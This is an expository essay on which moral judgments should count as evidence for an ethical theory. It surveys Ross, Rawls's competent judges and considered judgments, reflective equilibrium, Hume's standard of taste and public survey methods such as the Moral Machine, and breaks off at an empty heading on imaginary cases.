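# Which moral judgments should count as evidence for an ethical theory

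## Moral judgments as evidence for a theory

An ethical theory is a general account of what makes actions right or wrong. Philosophers mostly test such theories against moral judgments, which are verdicts that something is right, wrong, just, good or bad. A theory that implies slavery is acceptable loses support because nearly everyone judges otherwise. But people's judgments conflict, and some come from prejudice, self-interest or haste, so anyone who uses them as evidence has to decide which judgments to use, and whose. Philosophers have proposed criteria based on the person's character and confidence, the circumstances in which they judge, and the stability of their verdict. Whether any of these criteria works depends on how a moral judgment can support a theory.

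In a stock example, a mob in a small town wants a man put to death for a crime, and hundreds of people will die in a riot unless the sheriff frames someone he knows to be innocent. Utilitarianism in its simplest form holds that the right act is the one that produces the most good. Since hundreds of lives outweigh one, this implies that the sheriff should frame the man. Many people firmly judge that he should not, so either the principle or their judgment must be wrong.

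McCloskey (1965), in *A non-utilitarian approach to punishment*, rejected utilitarianism because he argued that, applied consistently, it requires unjust punishments that the common moral consciousness cannot accept. Sprigge (1965), in *A utilitarian reply to Dr. McCloskey*, answered that such examples are often fanciful and so lose much of their force. He added that if utilitarianism never clashed with what comes naturally to ordinary people, it could not be used to criticize anyone's morality. Smart (1961), in *An outline of a system of utilitarian ethics*, had already complained that ordinary ethical thinking is often muddled. Sprigge's second point shows that some judgments must be revised to fit a theory, but it gives no reason to think that the judgment about the sheriff is one of them.

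### The comparison with science

The British philosopher W. D. Ross thought that firm judgments should normally prevail over theory, and he defended this view in *The Right and the Good* (1930) while attacking the utilitarian account of promises. He imagined a promise that would bring 1,000 units of good to its recipient if kept and 1,001 units to somebody else if broken. Utilitarians reply that the case never arises, because breaking a promise also weakens general trust in promises. Ross therefore raised the second figure until breaking the promise came out slightly ahead even after counting the loss of trust, and asked whether anyone really thinks that so small a surplus cancels the obligation. He was sure that on reflection most people do not, and he rejected the theory on that ground.

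Ross held that "the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people are the data of ethics", as sense-perceptions are the data of a natural science. This was his reply to the objection that theory ought to correct what people think. Some data are illusory in both fields, but scientists discard a perception only when it conflicts with more accurate ones. Ross thought moral philosophers should likewise discard a conviction only when it conflicts with others that stand up better to reflection, and never just to make a theory simpler. He trusted these convictions partly because he thought they contained the accumulated reflection of many generations, and partly because he took some of them to be knowledge rather than opinion.

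He did not extend that trust to every verdict. In the book's second chapter, *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, he held that certain general truths are self-evident, such as that a promise as such creates some claim on the person who made it. But he considered a verdict about what to do in a particular situation, where several such claims compete, only a more or less probable opinion. On this view, the secure evidence in the sheriff's case is the judgment that injuring an innocent man counts heavily against the act. The example was designed to produce a less secure judgment, that the sheriff must refuse even if hundreds of people would die as a result.

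It is also not entirely clear whose convictions Ross meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *William David Ross* (2010) notes that he sometimes claims to speak for thoughtful and well-educated people and sometimes for the "plain man". If the two groups have different convictions, he has a problem, because he faults rival theories for conflicting with what plain men think.

Ross pointed out where his comparison fails. What educated people believe about physics before they study it is not the data of physics, because such beliefs are interpretations of sense-experience, often bad ones, and physicists can appeal to the experience itself. "In ethics no such appeal is possible", he wrote, because people have no more direct access to facts about rightness than by thinking about them. A chemist who distrusts a thermometer can test it in melting ice, whose temperature is known. But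 no one has established the rightness of any set of acts without relying on moral judgments, so a moral judgment can only be checked against other moral judgments or arguments that rest on them.

This limits what anyone can show about a criterion. To prove that calm people make better moral judgments than angry ones, a researcher would want to compare both groups' judgments with the correct answers, but there is no list of correct answers to use. The argument for calmness has to rest on how anger affects people's thinking in other fields, or on the few moral questions whose answers hardly anyone doubts.

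In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, John Rawls (1951) compared ethics to inductive logic, the study of how far a body of evidence supports a conclusion. Inductive logicians start from the judgments of credibility that people make in daily life and in science, and look for rules that would yield the same judgments. Rawls proposed to start from competent people's verdicts on conflicts of interest, and to look for principles that would lead anyone who applied them to the same cases to the same verdicts. He called such a set of principles an explication.

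A good match was only Rawls's first test. Competent people should also freely accept the principles after open discussion, and the principles should settle questions that had puzzled those people before, such as questions about punishment, much as a scientific theory gains credit by explaining facts it was not designed for. A principle should also sometimes be able to override a judgment. Rawls noted that people often blame others for their character, although they accept a rule that nobody deserves blame for traits they would have had even if they had chosen otherwise. When someone points out the conflict, they frequently withdraw the blame and keep the rule.

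That last test is closer than it seems to the view of Ross, who would not let a theory overrule a conviction. In Rawls's example a conviction still decides the matter, because the rule overturns the verdict only if people sense on reflection that the verdict is mistaken and the rule is not.

Rawls's comparison of ethics to logic has one advantage over Ross's, because no measurement can certify a rule of evidence, just as none can certify a moral judgment. But inductive rules have a track record, and Rawls cited the development of science as a sign that people can tell true from false. The corresponding sign for ethics would be the successful formulation of moral principles, which his method was supposed to deliver. Until it does, the human capacity to know right from wrong is an assumption, and Rawls presented it as one.

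### Reflective equilibrium

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls gave the name "reflective equilibrium" to the state we aim for when we adjust judgments and principles to fit each other. He drew in part on Nelson Goodman, who had argued that rules of logic and particular inferences justify each other through mutual correction (Kauppinen and Hirvelä 2022, *Reflective Equilibrium*).

A judgment here is something that a person actually holds. A principle is a general statement that someone proposes to account for many judgments and extend them to new cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* warns against equating this distinction with the one between the particular and the general. For example, "Racial discrimination is unjust" is general, but it is still a judgment for anyone who holds it as a conviction. A person reaches reflective equilibrium when their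 judgments and principles agree after they have revised each in light of the other.

The sheriff's case illustrates one round of the process. The utilitarian begins with the principle that an act's consequences determine whether it is right, which conflicts with the judgment that the sheriff must not frame the man. Course notes from the University of Maryland describe a common response, amending the principle to rule-utilitarianism. Under this version, people judge acts by rules and rules by their usefulness, and they calculate consequences directly only where no rule applies or where rules conflict. A rule against punishing the innocent is very useful, so the sheriff must refuse to frame the man, and the principle now agrees with the judgment.

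The agreement may not last, and McCloskey denied that rule-utilitarianism did any better than simple utilitarianism on punishment. Suppose he describes a society in which a rule that occasionally permits framing an innocent person would do more good than a strict prohibition. The utilitarian can amend the principle again, or may decide that their judgment depended on how ordinary societies work and withdraw it for this unusual one.

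Someone who smooths out a few irregularities in their starting judgments and stops once their principles fit them has reached a narrow reflective equilibrium. A wide one also requires weighing rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant background theories, for instance in psychology or economics. Wide reflection can change a person's outlook a great deal. Rawls considered even the firmest convictions only "provisional fixed points". He also doubted that anyone could complete the process, since it would ideally include every plausible principle and every argument about it.

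Kauppinen and Hirvelä illustrate the wide version with an imaginary inquirer, Oona, who wants to know what makes a distribution of wealth just. She believes that hard work deserves a reward, that taxes should provide a good life for everyone and that the present American economic system is unjust. She also believes that determinism is true and that it rules out moral responsibility. She compares two principles. The first is roughly utilitarian and requires society to maximise total well-being. The second is close to Rawls's and requires fair access to social advantage, while letting people keep what they deserve under rules that most benefit the worst-off. Her determinism favours the first, because if nobody is responsible for anything, she can drop her belief that hard work deserves a reward. But Oona trusts her ethical beliefs more than her metaphysics. She settles on the second principle,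 replaces "deserve" with "are entitled to", and narrows her belief about taxes to the claim that they should pay for education and health care.

### Three jobs for a criterion

Before Oona compares the principles, she sets aside her belief about the American economy because she suspects that it comes from envy or from ignorance of how the system works. She is applying a filter, a rule that decides before theorising begins whether a judgment may count as evidence. Later, when desert and determinism conflict, she weighs her beliefs, letting those she is surer of count for more. A judgment with little weight may still gain support from a principle that explains it, but one that she has excluded cannot.

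The third job is to define what is correct. A philosopher might hold that an act is right *because* a calm, informed and impartial person would approve of it. The traits that Oona could use to pick out trustworthy judgments would then be part of what rightness is.

The first two jobs belong to the evidential use of good judges, in which their verdict is a sign of what is right. In the constitutive use, their verdict makes something right. Similarly, a skilled valuer's estimate of what a painting will fetch at auction is evidence about the price but can be wrong, whereas the winning bid cannot be wrong because it sets the price.

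The two uses require different defences of calmness. Someone who prefers calm judges as a source of evidence has to explain why calm people detect wrongs more reliably, and must admit that a calm judge may be mistaken where an angry one is right. Someone who defines rightness by calm approval has to explain why calm reactions have the authority to settle what is right, rather than why they detect wrongs reliably. On this second view, any change to the list of traits may also change which acts are right.

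Rawls's 1951 procedure is evidential. He looked for the people "most likely to make correct decisions" and then for those of their judgments most likely to be correct. This way of speaking makes sense only if a competent judge can miss the correct answer. (By 1974 he had a further use for judgments. He proposed to set moral truth aside and study the moral conceptions that people hold, so that judgments became evidence about the judge. On that reading a faithful description of a bigot's outlook would count as a success. Most later writers, Kauppinen and Hirvelä report, have ignored this and treated the method as a way to justify moral beliefs.)

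A constitutive reading is attractive because it answers a standard objection to reflective equilibrium. False beliefs can support one another just as well as true ones, so coherence is poor evidence of truth. One reply is constructivism, the view that moral truths depend on coherent sets of moral beliefs. On this view, torture is wrong because the belief that it is wrong has a place in such a set, so there is no gap between coherence and truth. Kauppinen and Hirvelä note that few philosophers accept this. The wrongness of torture does not seem to depend on anyone's beliefs, and the view allows that torture might be wrong for one person and not for another whose beliefs cohere differently.

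Those who still treat moral judgments as evidence need another answer. Richard Brandt, a critic of Rawls, held that the starting points must have some initial credibility, meaning a reason to believe them apart from their fit with other beliefs. Kauppinen and Hirvelä agree and suggest a possible source of this credibility. If people form their considered judgments in ways that do not in fact tend to lead to error, that alone may give the judgments some support. A filter would then also help explain why the judgments that pass it are evidence at all, provided that it really removes the sources of error.

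### Doing without a filter

The American philosopher David Lewis saw no need for special rules about which moral judgments count as evidence. In a 1983 passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that our intuitions "are simply opinions", and so are philosophical theories. Some are commonsensical and others sophisticated, and people hold some more firmly than others. Lewis thought a reasonable goal for a philosopher is to bring them all into equilibrium. His one condition for success was that the theory must not contradict what its author cannot help thinking outside the philosophy room.

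This permissive view gives the utilitarian principle and the verdict on the sheriff the same initial standing. Oona would keep both her belief about the economy and her suspicion that envy produced it, and see which of the two survived. Philosophers would not have to say in advance what makes a moral judgment reliable, which is hard to do without already knowing which judgments are correct. But if most of a person's initial judgments are biased in the same direction, mutual adjustment may strengthen the bias, because the few judgments that could have corrected it are the ones that fail to fit. Rawls's 1971 filter is meant to catch such errors before the adjustment begins. It admits only judgments that people make with the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly.

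## Whose judgments count: the competent judge and the reasonable person

Twenty years before he proposed that filter, in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls first defined a class of "competent moral judges" and only then asked which of their judgments to use. These judges must each have a certain degree of intelligence, knowledge, reasonableness, and what he called sympathetic knowledge of human interests.

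### The four traits

Rawls defined intelligence as the ability that psychologists try to measure with intelligence tests, and he thought a competent judge needs no more than the normal amount. He assumed that people of normal intelligence have moral insight just as brilliant people do. If he was right, a higher threshold would exclude good evidence, and someone who clears the threshold easily has no more authority than someone who barely clears it.

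A competent judge should have two kinds of knowledge. Suppose that a town wants to flood a valley for a reservoir, and a farmer living there refuses to sell his land. The judge should know what the average intelligent adult knows about the world and the usual consequences of common actions, for example that people who lose their homes often lose their neighbours too. The judge should also know the particular facts of the dispute, such as how short of water the town is and whether another valley would do. Rawls's reason was that the more people know, the more likely they are to succeed in finding out more.

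Rawls's "reasonable man" passes four tests. He is willing to use the criteria of inductive logic to decide what to believe, so he would want evidence for the engineers' forecast of a drought. When he faces a moral question, he looks for reasons for and against each possible course of action. He keeps an open mind, so he will reconsider an opinion he already holds if given new evidence or arguments. And he tries to know his own emotional, intellectual and moral leanings and to allow for them. He knows that bias can affect him even when he tries his hardest to cancel it, but he does not conclude that it will decide his judgment whatever he does. Someone who grew up on a farm, for example, should suspect that he favours the farmer but should still make a judgment.

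The fourth trait is an understanding of the interests in conflict. One way to understand an interest is to have had it. Someone who has loved a piece of land knows what the farmer stands to lose. Nobody has had every interest, so Rawls also accepted imaginative experience, provided that judges do not measure an interest's worth by their own preferences. A city-dweller who finds farming dull must work out what it means to someone who does not. Finally, judges must be able, and must want, to consider all the competing interests together and appraise each as carefully as if it were their own before giving the verdict that their sense of justice requires.

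Everyday descriptions of a good moral judge fit this list fairly well. "Intellectual maturity" covers normal intelligence, general knowledge and the first three tests of reasonableness. "Sensitivity to others" corresponds to sympathetic knowledge. "Honesty" is harder to place, because Rawls required competent judges to be honest with themselves about their biases, but not to tell other people the truth. A habitual liar could therefore qualify, but he would be useless to a researcher, who needs judges to report the verdicts they actually reach.

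Rawls admitted that the tests are vague and that many people would be hard to classify. He thought this did little harm, because the description fits a type of person everyone recognises. We call such people reasonable or impartial, and we want them to decide cases in which our own interests are at stake. To anyone who still asked why their judgments should count, he replied that hardly anyone would prefer the judgments of people who are ignorant of the facts, mentally ill or under emotional duress. This supports excluding people who plainly lack the traits. It helps much less when two people who have the traits disagree about the farmer, and one is a little more sympathetic while the other is a little better informed.

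### Hume's true judges

Almost two centuries earlier, the Scottish philosopher David Hume had drawn up a similar list for critics of art in *Of the Standard of Taste*. He started from the view that beauty is a feeling in the people who look or read, not a quality in the object. Yet hardly anyone believes that all such feelings are equally good, so Hume looked for good judges. They have strong sense and a delicate imagination, have practised, have compared many works, and have cleared their minds of prejudice. Their joint verdict, he wrote, "is the true standard of taste and beauty".

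Hume defined delicacy as the ability to notice every ingredient in a work, and he illustrated it with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a barrel of wine. One finds it good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other detects iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. The kinsmen would have had the better palates even if nobody had found the key, but it would have been harder to convince the bystanders. Ethics has no such physical proof, and Hume conceded that criticism often has none either. He proposed using argument instead, by showing the bad critic that a principle he already accepts in other examples applies to the work in front of him.

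Hume and Rawls both list good sense and freedom from prejudice, and Hume's delicacy plays a role in judging a poem similar to that of Rawls's sympathetic knowledge in judging a conflict of interests. But Hume thought true judges were very rare because most people lack at least one of the traits, whereas Rawls expected to find his traits, at least to some degree, in people everywhere. Rawls's definition also omits practice and comparison, although someone who has settled a hundred land disputes might well judge the next one better. Hume treated the judges' joint verdict as the standard itself, which looks like the constitutive use, whereas Rawls's use was evidential.

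Hume saw that he had to explain how anyone could recognise a true judge. He answered that this is a question of fact, which people can dispute with evidence like any other. But he also held that the best way to establish a person's delicacy of taste is to appeal to models that people in many nations and ages have admired. A critic's admiration for Homer, for example, is partly what shows that the critic is good. The argument would be circular if Homer's greatness rested in turn on the approval of good critics. Hume avoids this only to the extent that the long agreement of ordinary readers supports Homer's greatness independently.

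Hume's own essay also shows how hard it is to know whether one is unprejudiced. He dismissed the Quran as a "wild and absurd performance" and assumed that the coarsest painting would fill "a peasant or Indian" with admiration. He seems not to have noticed this kind of leaning, which Rawls's reasonable man must look for in himself.

### Two safeguards

Rawls did not define competent judges by the conclusions they reach in particular cases or the principles they hold. On his method, one reason to accept a principle is that competent judges seem to apply it intuitively, but this would be no reason if applying the principle were what made them competent. If verdicts could determine competence, a utilitarian could count as competent only people who would frame the innocent man, and then claim that every competent judge supports utilitarianism.

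Rawls's second safeguard restricts the traits to those that, in general experience, people need in order to gain knowledge. He had ideologies in mind, which he accused of claiming a monopoly on truth and justice for some race, social class or institution. Unlike intelligence and open-mindedness, belonging to a class has no known connection with finding things out.

The first safeguard is hard to apply in practice. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, point out that until recently very many people held views that now seem plainly prejudiced, about the subordinate role of women, the superiority of white people or the treatment of heretics. Some of these people were surely intelligent, well informed for their time and practised at arguing both sides of a question. Rawls ruled out inferring incompetence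 from a verdict, so we cannot conclude from their defence of slavery that they must have lacked sympathetic knowledge, however tempting that is.

A critic who calls a defender of slavery an incompetent judge needs evidence other than his defence of slavery. The critic could ask whether the man had ever tried to find out what enslaved people wanted, or had described their lives in a way they would have recognised. If he had done neither, it is fair to exclude him. Without such evidence, Rawls has to count him as a judge and rely on other judges to correct him, or on a principle that people find more convincing than his verdict.

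The second safeguard keeps out open privilege, but the first test of reasonableness may exclude people Rawls did not mean to exclude. Many people take their moral views from revelation, and Rawls remarked later in the same paper that the articles of religious faiths usually cannot meet inductive criteria and that believers are often glad to say so. On a strict reading, requiring judges to be willing to let inductive logic decide what they believe would disqualify a large part of humanity. On a milder reading, the test concerns only the factual claims that bear on a dispute, and a devout judge can pass it. The milder reading fits what Rawls wrote about the Inquisition. He condemned it because it acted against other people on the unsupported belief that heretics increase the number of the damned, and he added that no one thinks it unjust merely to hold a religious belief.

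Sympathetic knowledge also varies with social position, which affects which interests a person has experienced. A judge who has been poor can remember poverty, which a judge who has never been poor has to imagine. Neither has the advantage in every dispute, since the one who has been poor may know nothing of what the other cares about. But a panel of competent judges all from one class will understand some interests better than others, and none of the tests Rawls applies to individual judges will reveal this.

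### The egoist's complaint

A more serious doubt about sympathetic knowledge is whether it is a condition of knowing anything or already a moral demand. An egoist, who holds that people ought to do only what serves their own interests, may be intelligent, well informed and aware of her biases, and may understand exactly what the valley means to the farmer. But she has no desire to appraise his interest as carefully as her own, because she does not see why it should matter to her, so she is not competent by Rawls's definition. When the remaining judges agree on principles that condemn egoism, she can reply that his definition had already excluded egoists from judging.

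Rawls's wording partly supports her. He wrote that the intellectual virtues "are found to foster" the conditions for success in every kind of inquiry, but only that the habits of sympathy "are believed to be necessary for making fair decisions on moral issues". The first claim rests on experience in many fields, while the second is a belief about fairness that the egoist does not share.

The trait also resembles some of the principles that Rawls proposes in the same paper, such as that judges must evaluate all the claims in a conflict by the same principles, and that every claim deserves to be satisfied unless there is a reason to refuse it. People chosen for giving every interest equal care would probably accept both, so their agreement is rather weak evidence for these principles. The restriction to *human* interests has a similar effect. Someone with no feeling for animals could be a fully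 competent judge, although Savulescu and colleagues suggest that people may come to see our priority for humans over animals as a prejudice.

Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, makes a broader charge of bias. He complains that the procedure promises objectivity but that Rawls, in essay after essay, uses it to confirm his own liberal outlook. Alican grants that a good procedure would favour the right answer, but whether liberalism is the right answer is itself disputed. His explanation concerns the requirement that judgments and principles command agreement across times and cultures, rather than the traits of the judge. He doubts that distinctively liberal principles could meet that requirement. The judge's traits may also contribute. If people who are open-minded and attentive to everyone's interests already tend to be liberals, choosing judges for those traits partly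 determines the result before anyone has judged a case.

The best defence of Rawls is that he asked judges to examine every interest with equal care, but not to give every interest equal weight. A judge may study the town's need for water and the farmer's attachment to his land with equal care and still decide that the farmer, as the owner, may refuse. A competent judge can also conclude that parents ought to put their own children first, so the definition does not rule out partiality to family and friends. It does not even rule out egoism as a principle, because anyone may propose it and competent judges may accept it after discussion. Rawls excludes only people who refuse to examine some of the interests involved, because the disputes he wanted to settle are conflicts between interests and such people are missing part of the evidence.

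This seems right about attention, but Rawls goes further. He asks judges to work out what they would think just if each interest were as thoroughly their own as it is in fact someone else's. People commonly sacrifice one of their own interests for a larger one, as when they give up a holiday to pay for a course. A judge who pictured every interest in the dispute as his own might accept the farmer's loss for the same reason, as a utilitarian would. He need not reason this way, because Rawls requires the verdict to come from the judge's sense of justice and not from a preference among outcomes. Still, the exercise gives utilitarians a slight advantage that a believer in property rights could reasonably object to.

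The egoist's objection is therefore partly right. Agreement among Rawls's judges can support one account of fairness over another, for instance on how much ownership should count against need. But it cannot answer someone who doubts that other people's interests matter, because Rawls admitted only judges who already think those interests are worth caring about.

### From competent judges to reasonable citizens

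Rawls did not repeat this definition in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) or afterwards. In that book he filtered judgments instead of judges. He kept some of the old traits by requiring ability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with being reasonably well informed, but the theorist no longer has to find a special class of judges. Rawls supposed that everyone has the whole form of a moral conception within them, and that accurately describing one educated person's sense of justice might be a good start for a theory. He wrote that, for the purposes of the book, only the views of the reader and the author count.

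He was not entirely consistent about this. Baderin (2017) notes in *Reflective equilibrium: individual or public?* that when he later proposed to study moral conceptions, he described the theorist as an observer of *other people's* conceptions.

R. M. Hare, a British moral philosopher and critic of the whole method, objected to the remark about the reader and the author. Weissbord reports in *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories* that Hare thought Rawls and the readers who happen to share his judgments would enjoy "a cosy unanimity" and congratulate themselves on having reached the truth. Peter Singer objected that if two societies had different considered judgments, a different theory would be valid in each and neither society would be wrong.

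O'Neil (1976), in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, replied that Rawls uses only those judgments on which competent judges agree, and that every justification must appeal to a moral consensus at some point. He was prepared to accept relativism if the competent judges of different societies turned out to have nothing in common, though he thought this unlikely. This is a fair defence of the 1951 paper, but it works less well for the book Hare was attacking, because nobody has examined the competence of its author and reader, who may agree simply because they had the same education.

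Rawls used the word "reasonable" again in *Political Liberalism* (1993), but in a different sense. Reasonable citizens are now those who are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and keep to them if others do, and who accept that thoughtful people will go on disagreeing about religion and the good life. They may be utilitarians, Kantians or members of a church. Rawls hoped that each group could endorse the same liberal principles for its own reasons, an agreement he called an overlapping consensus.

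In 1951 Rawls called people reasonable because their judgments were more likely to be correct, but in 1993 reasonable people were those to whom political principles had to be acceptable. He could make the later definition openly moral because he no longer presented their agreement as a sign of an independent moral truth. The egoist is still excluded, but now because she will not cooperate on fair terms.

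### Philosophers as judges

Anyone who wants evidence about what is right still needs a source of judgments. In 1951 Rawls proposed to take his examples from decisions that seem to be the settled result of discussion among moralists, jurists and others who have thought about the question. He did not test anybody. In what Baderin calls the most widely adopted account of reflective equilibrium, individual philosophers supply both the judgments and the principles, and make all the adjustments themselves.

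There is some case for relying on moral philosophers' judgments, since their work involves much of what Rawls's reasonable man does, such as looking for reasons on both sides and reconsidering old opinions. Savulescu and colleagues allow that philosophers' intuitions may be more refined than other people's. They also mention the argument that moral progress, including the abolition of the slave trade, came from people using careful ethical reasoning to challenge common intuitions. Baderin agrees that philosophers should be better than the general public at seeing how principles apply to cases.

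But skill in relating principles to cases is different from skill in judging the cases. A philosopher can see that a verdict on the reservoir contradicts some theory of property and still know no better than the farmer's neighbours whether the verdict is right. Philosophical training doesn't supply sympathetic knowledge either. Philosophers' backgrounds and life experience may be highly unusual, and Savulescu and colleagues warn that relying on philosophers could replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". Experiments also suggest that the wording of a case can sway philosophers as it does everyone else.

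Baderin's main argument is that the training itself is a disadvantage. Judgments about cases are supposed to test principles, so people should reach them without relying on the principles under test. A philosopher who has spent ten years defending a theory of desert will find it hard to judge a dispute over pay without relying on that theory, while a bus driver won't have that problem. Rawls had the same concern in 1951, when he excluded verdicts that people reach by consciously applying a principle, but his rule doesn't exclude the verdicts of a philosopher who applies one without noticing.

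Baderin considers whether philosophers might be reliable enough in other ways to outweigh this, and concludes that the case for their reliability is too weak. Her argument is most convincing when philosophers judge examples that bear directly on a theory they have defended in print. On other questions the difference between philosophers and other people is probably smaller, since a bus driver may also have learned principles from a church, a trade union or a political party.

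### Asking the public

The political philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit went furthest towards sharing the work of theorizing with the people they interviewed. For their book *Disadvantage* (2007), they conducted in-depth interviews and revised their theory in response, a method they called public reflective equilibrium. They took theories as well as intuitions from the interviewees, and in places described the interviewees as partners in the reasoning. They chose interviewees who had been disadvantaged themselves or who worked with disadvantaged people, a selection that resembles Rawls's test of direct acquaintance with the interests at stake. De-Shalit later recommended a much looser procedure, in which the researcher walks through different parts of a city and starts discussions with whoever comes along.

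Baderin thinks this method requires too much of the public, because few people hold anything as structured as a moral principle. The interviewees had plenty to say about disadvantage, but they often did not clearly distinguish between what people have, what they are able to do and what they actually do, and the theory depended on those distinctions.

People's views can also differ depending on whether a question is general or concrete. Baderin cites a study by Christopher Freiman and Shaun Nichols, whose participants rejected the general principle that people can deserve extra rewards for talents they were lucky to have. When the participants considered concrete cases in which one person outperformed another only through natural talent, they tended to say that the more talented person did deserve more. Wolff and de-Shalit give no rule for deciding which answer to keep. Baderin argues that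 they changed rather little in practice. They added the ability to communicate in the local language to their list of important capabilities, but more often they reinterpreted what people said to fit their existing categories.

Baderin's own proposal takes only judgments about particular cases from the public, while the philosopher supplies the principles and adjusts the two to each other. (David Miller, another political philosopher, had proposed nearly the reverse, in which the theorist looks for the principles the public already holds and gives less attention to its reactions to cases.) Baderin sees two benefits in her approach. The public's verdicts are more independent of philosophical theories, and a conviction shared by people who live very different lives has probably survived more challenges than one peculiar to a single person. She screens judgments by kind and does not examine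 the character of the people who make them.

That choice creates a problem in the study of talent. Baderin's method would count the verdicts on concrete cases and ignore the general rejection of luck, even though the vivid details of a case might have misled people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the further difficulty that the judgments to be revised are no longer the philosopher's own. Philosophers can change their own minds about a case after reflection, but if they come to doubt a bus driver's verdict, they can only leave it out or go back and argue with the driver. Arguing would bring them close to the partnership that Baderin rejected.

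Savulescu and colleagues use public attitudes to make policy for new technologies. Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online study in which Awad and colleagues asked millions of people around the world whom a driverless car should spare when it cannot avoid killing someone. The study produced over 40 million data points. People preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. However, they also favored people of high social status over those of low status, and people of a healthy weight over those who were overweight.

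In the method Savulescu and colleagues call collective reflective equilibrium, these preferences inform the policy but do not settle it. Deliberators look for coherence among public attitudes, behaviour and competing ethical principles, and they give the attitudes a larger role where reasonable people disagree about the ethics. An intuition gains support if people in many cultures share it, but loses its support if someone shows that it comes from prejudice or bias.

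Nobody could check millions of online respondents for open-mindedness or sympathy, so any screening has to be based on their answers. This makes Rawls's first safeguard hard to keep. Savulescu and colleagues think it obvious that policymakers should ignore a preference for saving one's own ethnic group, however strong it is. Almost everyone will agree, but Savulescu and colleagues reject the preference because of what it favours, without first showing how people came to have it. If a theorist excludes judgments because of their content, the theory's fit with the remaining ones is weaker evidence for it. They could reply that psychologists have ample evidence of bias in favour of one's own group, and that this evidence justifies the exclusion whatever the theorist thinks of the preference itself. That reply would be harder to make about the preference for saving the young, which could come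 from bias or from a sound view about how much life each person stands to lose.

*Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, a later paper on the same method, brings back Rawls's traits at a different stage. Researchers first learn the public's values through interviews and similar methods. The people who then deliberate should be informed of the facts, willing to reason and able to imagine the position of everyone the policy affects. This division of labour is sensible because only the people who sort the survey answers need to be competent judges, not the millions who give them. But it gives a small group a great deal of control, and the paper acknowledges that it is not yet clear how they should decide whether to modify a theory or an intuition when the two conflict.

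Selecting better judges would not remove every source of error. Savulescu and colleagues describe an earlier survey on driverless cars, with about 2,000 responses, in which 76 per cent of participants preferred cars that save the most lives. When participants rated their willingness to buy each type from 1 to 100, they gave about 50 to a car that protects its passengers and only 19 to one that would sacrifice them. They were as intelligent and sympathetic as before, but now they were thinking about their own families in the car.

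## Which of a judge's judgments count: the conditions on a considered judgment

Rawls expected competent judges to go wrong when their own interests were involved, as the car buyers apparently did. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, he therefore kept only the verdicts they had reached in circumstances favourable to getting the answer right. He called these considered judgments and set seven conditions for them.

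### The seven conditions of 1951

The first two conditions concern what the judge stands to lose or gain. She must be safe from any reasonably foreseeable consequence of her verdict, such as punishment for deciding a particular way. She must also have no immediate, personal gain to make from it. In the reservoir dispute, a magistrate whose house the losing side might burn down fails the first condition, and one who hopes her own building firm will build the dam fails the second. Rawls justified both conditions on the grounds that fear and partiality are known obstacles to finding out what is just.

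Third, the dispute must be a real conflict of interests, so verdicts on hypothetical cases do not count. Rawls also preferred disputes that are not especially difficult and are likely to come up in ordinary life, because people have had a chance to reflect on familiar problems. Fourth, the judge must have inquired carefully into the facts and given everyone concerned a fair opportunity to state their side. Rawls thought that a judge without the relevant facts could reach a just decision only by chance.

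Fifth, the judge must feel certain of the verdict, since Rawls thought it more useful to study judgments that seem right to the people who make them. Sixth, the verdict must be stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases the same way. Rawls saw no reason to trust a verdict on which competent people disagree.

The seventh condition is that the verdict be "intuitive with respect to ethical principles". Rawls meant that the judge must not derive her verdict by consciously and systematically applying an ethical principle. She may still study the facts at length, think through the effects of each decision, and even use a common-sense rule such as that promises ought to be kept. Rawls included this condition because he was going to test principles by whether they matched these verdicts, and a principle will always match verdicts that were derived from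 it.

The other conditions are meant to make a verdict more likely to be correct. This last condition has a different purpose, since a verdict that someone derives from a true principle is correct but still fails it.

### The shorter lists

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) asked for much less. He wrote that we can discard judgments we make hesitantly or with little confidence, in distress or fear, or when we could profit from them. The remaining judgments are made in circumstances where the usual excuses for a mistake do not apply. The person making them has the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly, "or at least, not the desire not to". Rawls denied that these criteria were arbitrary, because similar ones identify careful judgments on any subject.

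Rawls's later summary of his theory, *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), defines considered judgments in almost the same way. The definition, quoted in Rechnitzer and Schmidt's *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough* (2022), is slightly more cautious because it requires only that we *seem* to have the ability, the opportunity and the desire.

| *Outline* (1951) | *A Theory of Justice* (1971) | *Restatement* (2001) |
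|---|---|---|
| The judge is safe from the consequences of the verdict | The judge is not frightened | The familiar temptations are absent |
| The judge has nothing immediate and personal to gain | The judge does not stand to gain one way or the other | The judge has no apparent interest in judging unsoundly |
| The conflict is real, and preferably an ordinary one | No such condition | No such condition |
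| The judge has inquired carefully and heard all sides | Only a general requirement of ability and opportunity | The same general requirement |
| The judge feels certain | The judge does not hesitate and has some confidence | Not part of the definition |
| Competent judges agree on similar cases, at different times | No such condition | No such condition |
| The judge did not consciously derive the verdict from a principle | No such condition | No such condition |
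| No separate condition | The judge is not upset | Only a general requirement of favourable conditions |

By 1971 Rawls no longer required that the case be real, that all sides be heard, that other judges agree, or that the judge avoid consciously applying principles. In 1951 he had written that each condition "is required", whereas the later list gives examples of judgments that a theorist may leave aside.

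Rawls also changed what he counted as a considered judgment. In 1951 it was always a verdict on a particular case, which stated which interest should prevail given the facts but gave no reasons. Rawls later counted convictions at every level of generality, and he wanted principles that would lead people to their judgments "with their supporting reasons". A principle that gives the right answer about the reservoir for a reason nobody accepts would have matched the evidence in 1951, but it fails the later test.

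### Imaginary cases

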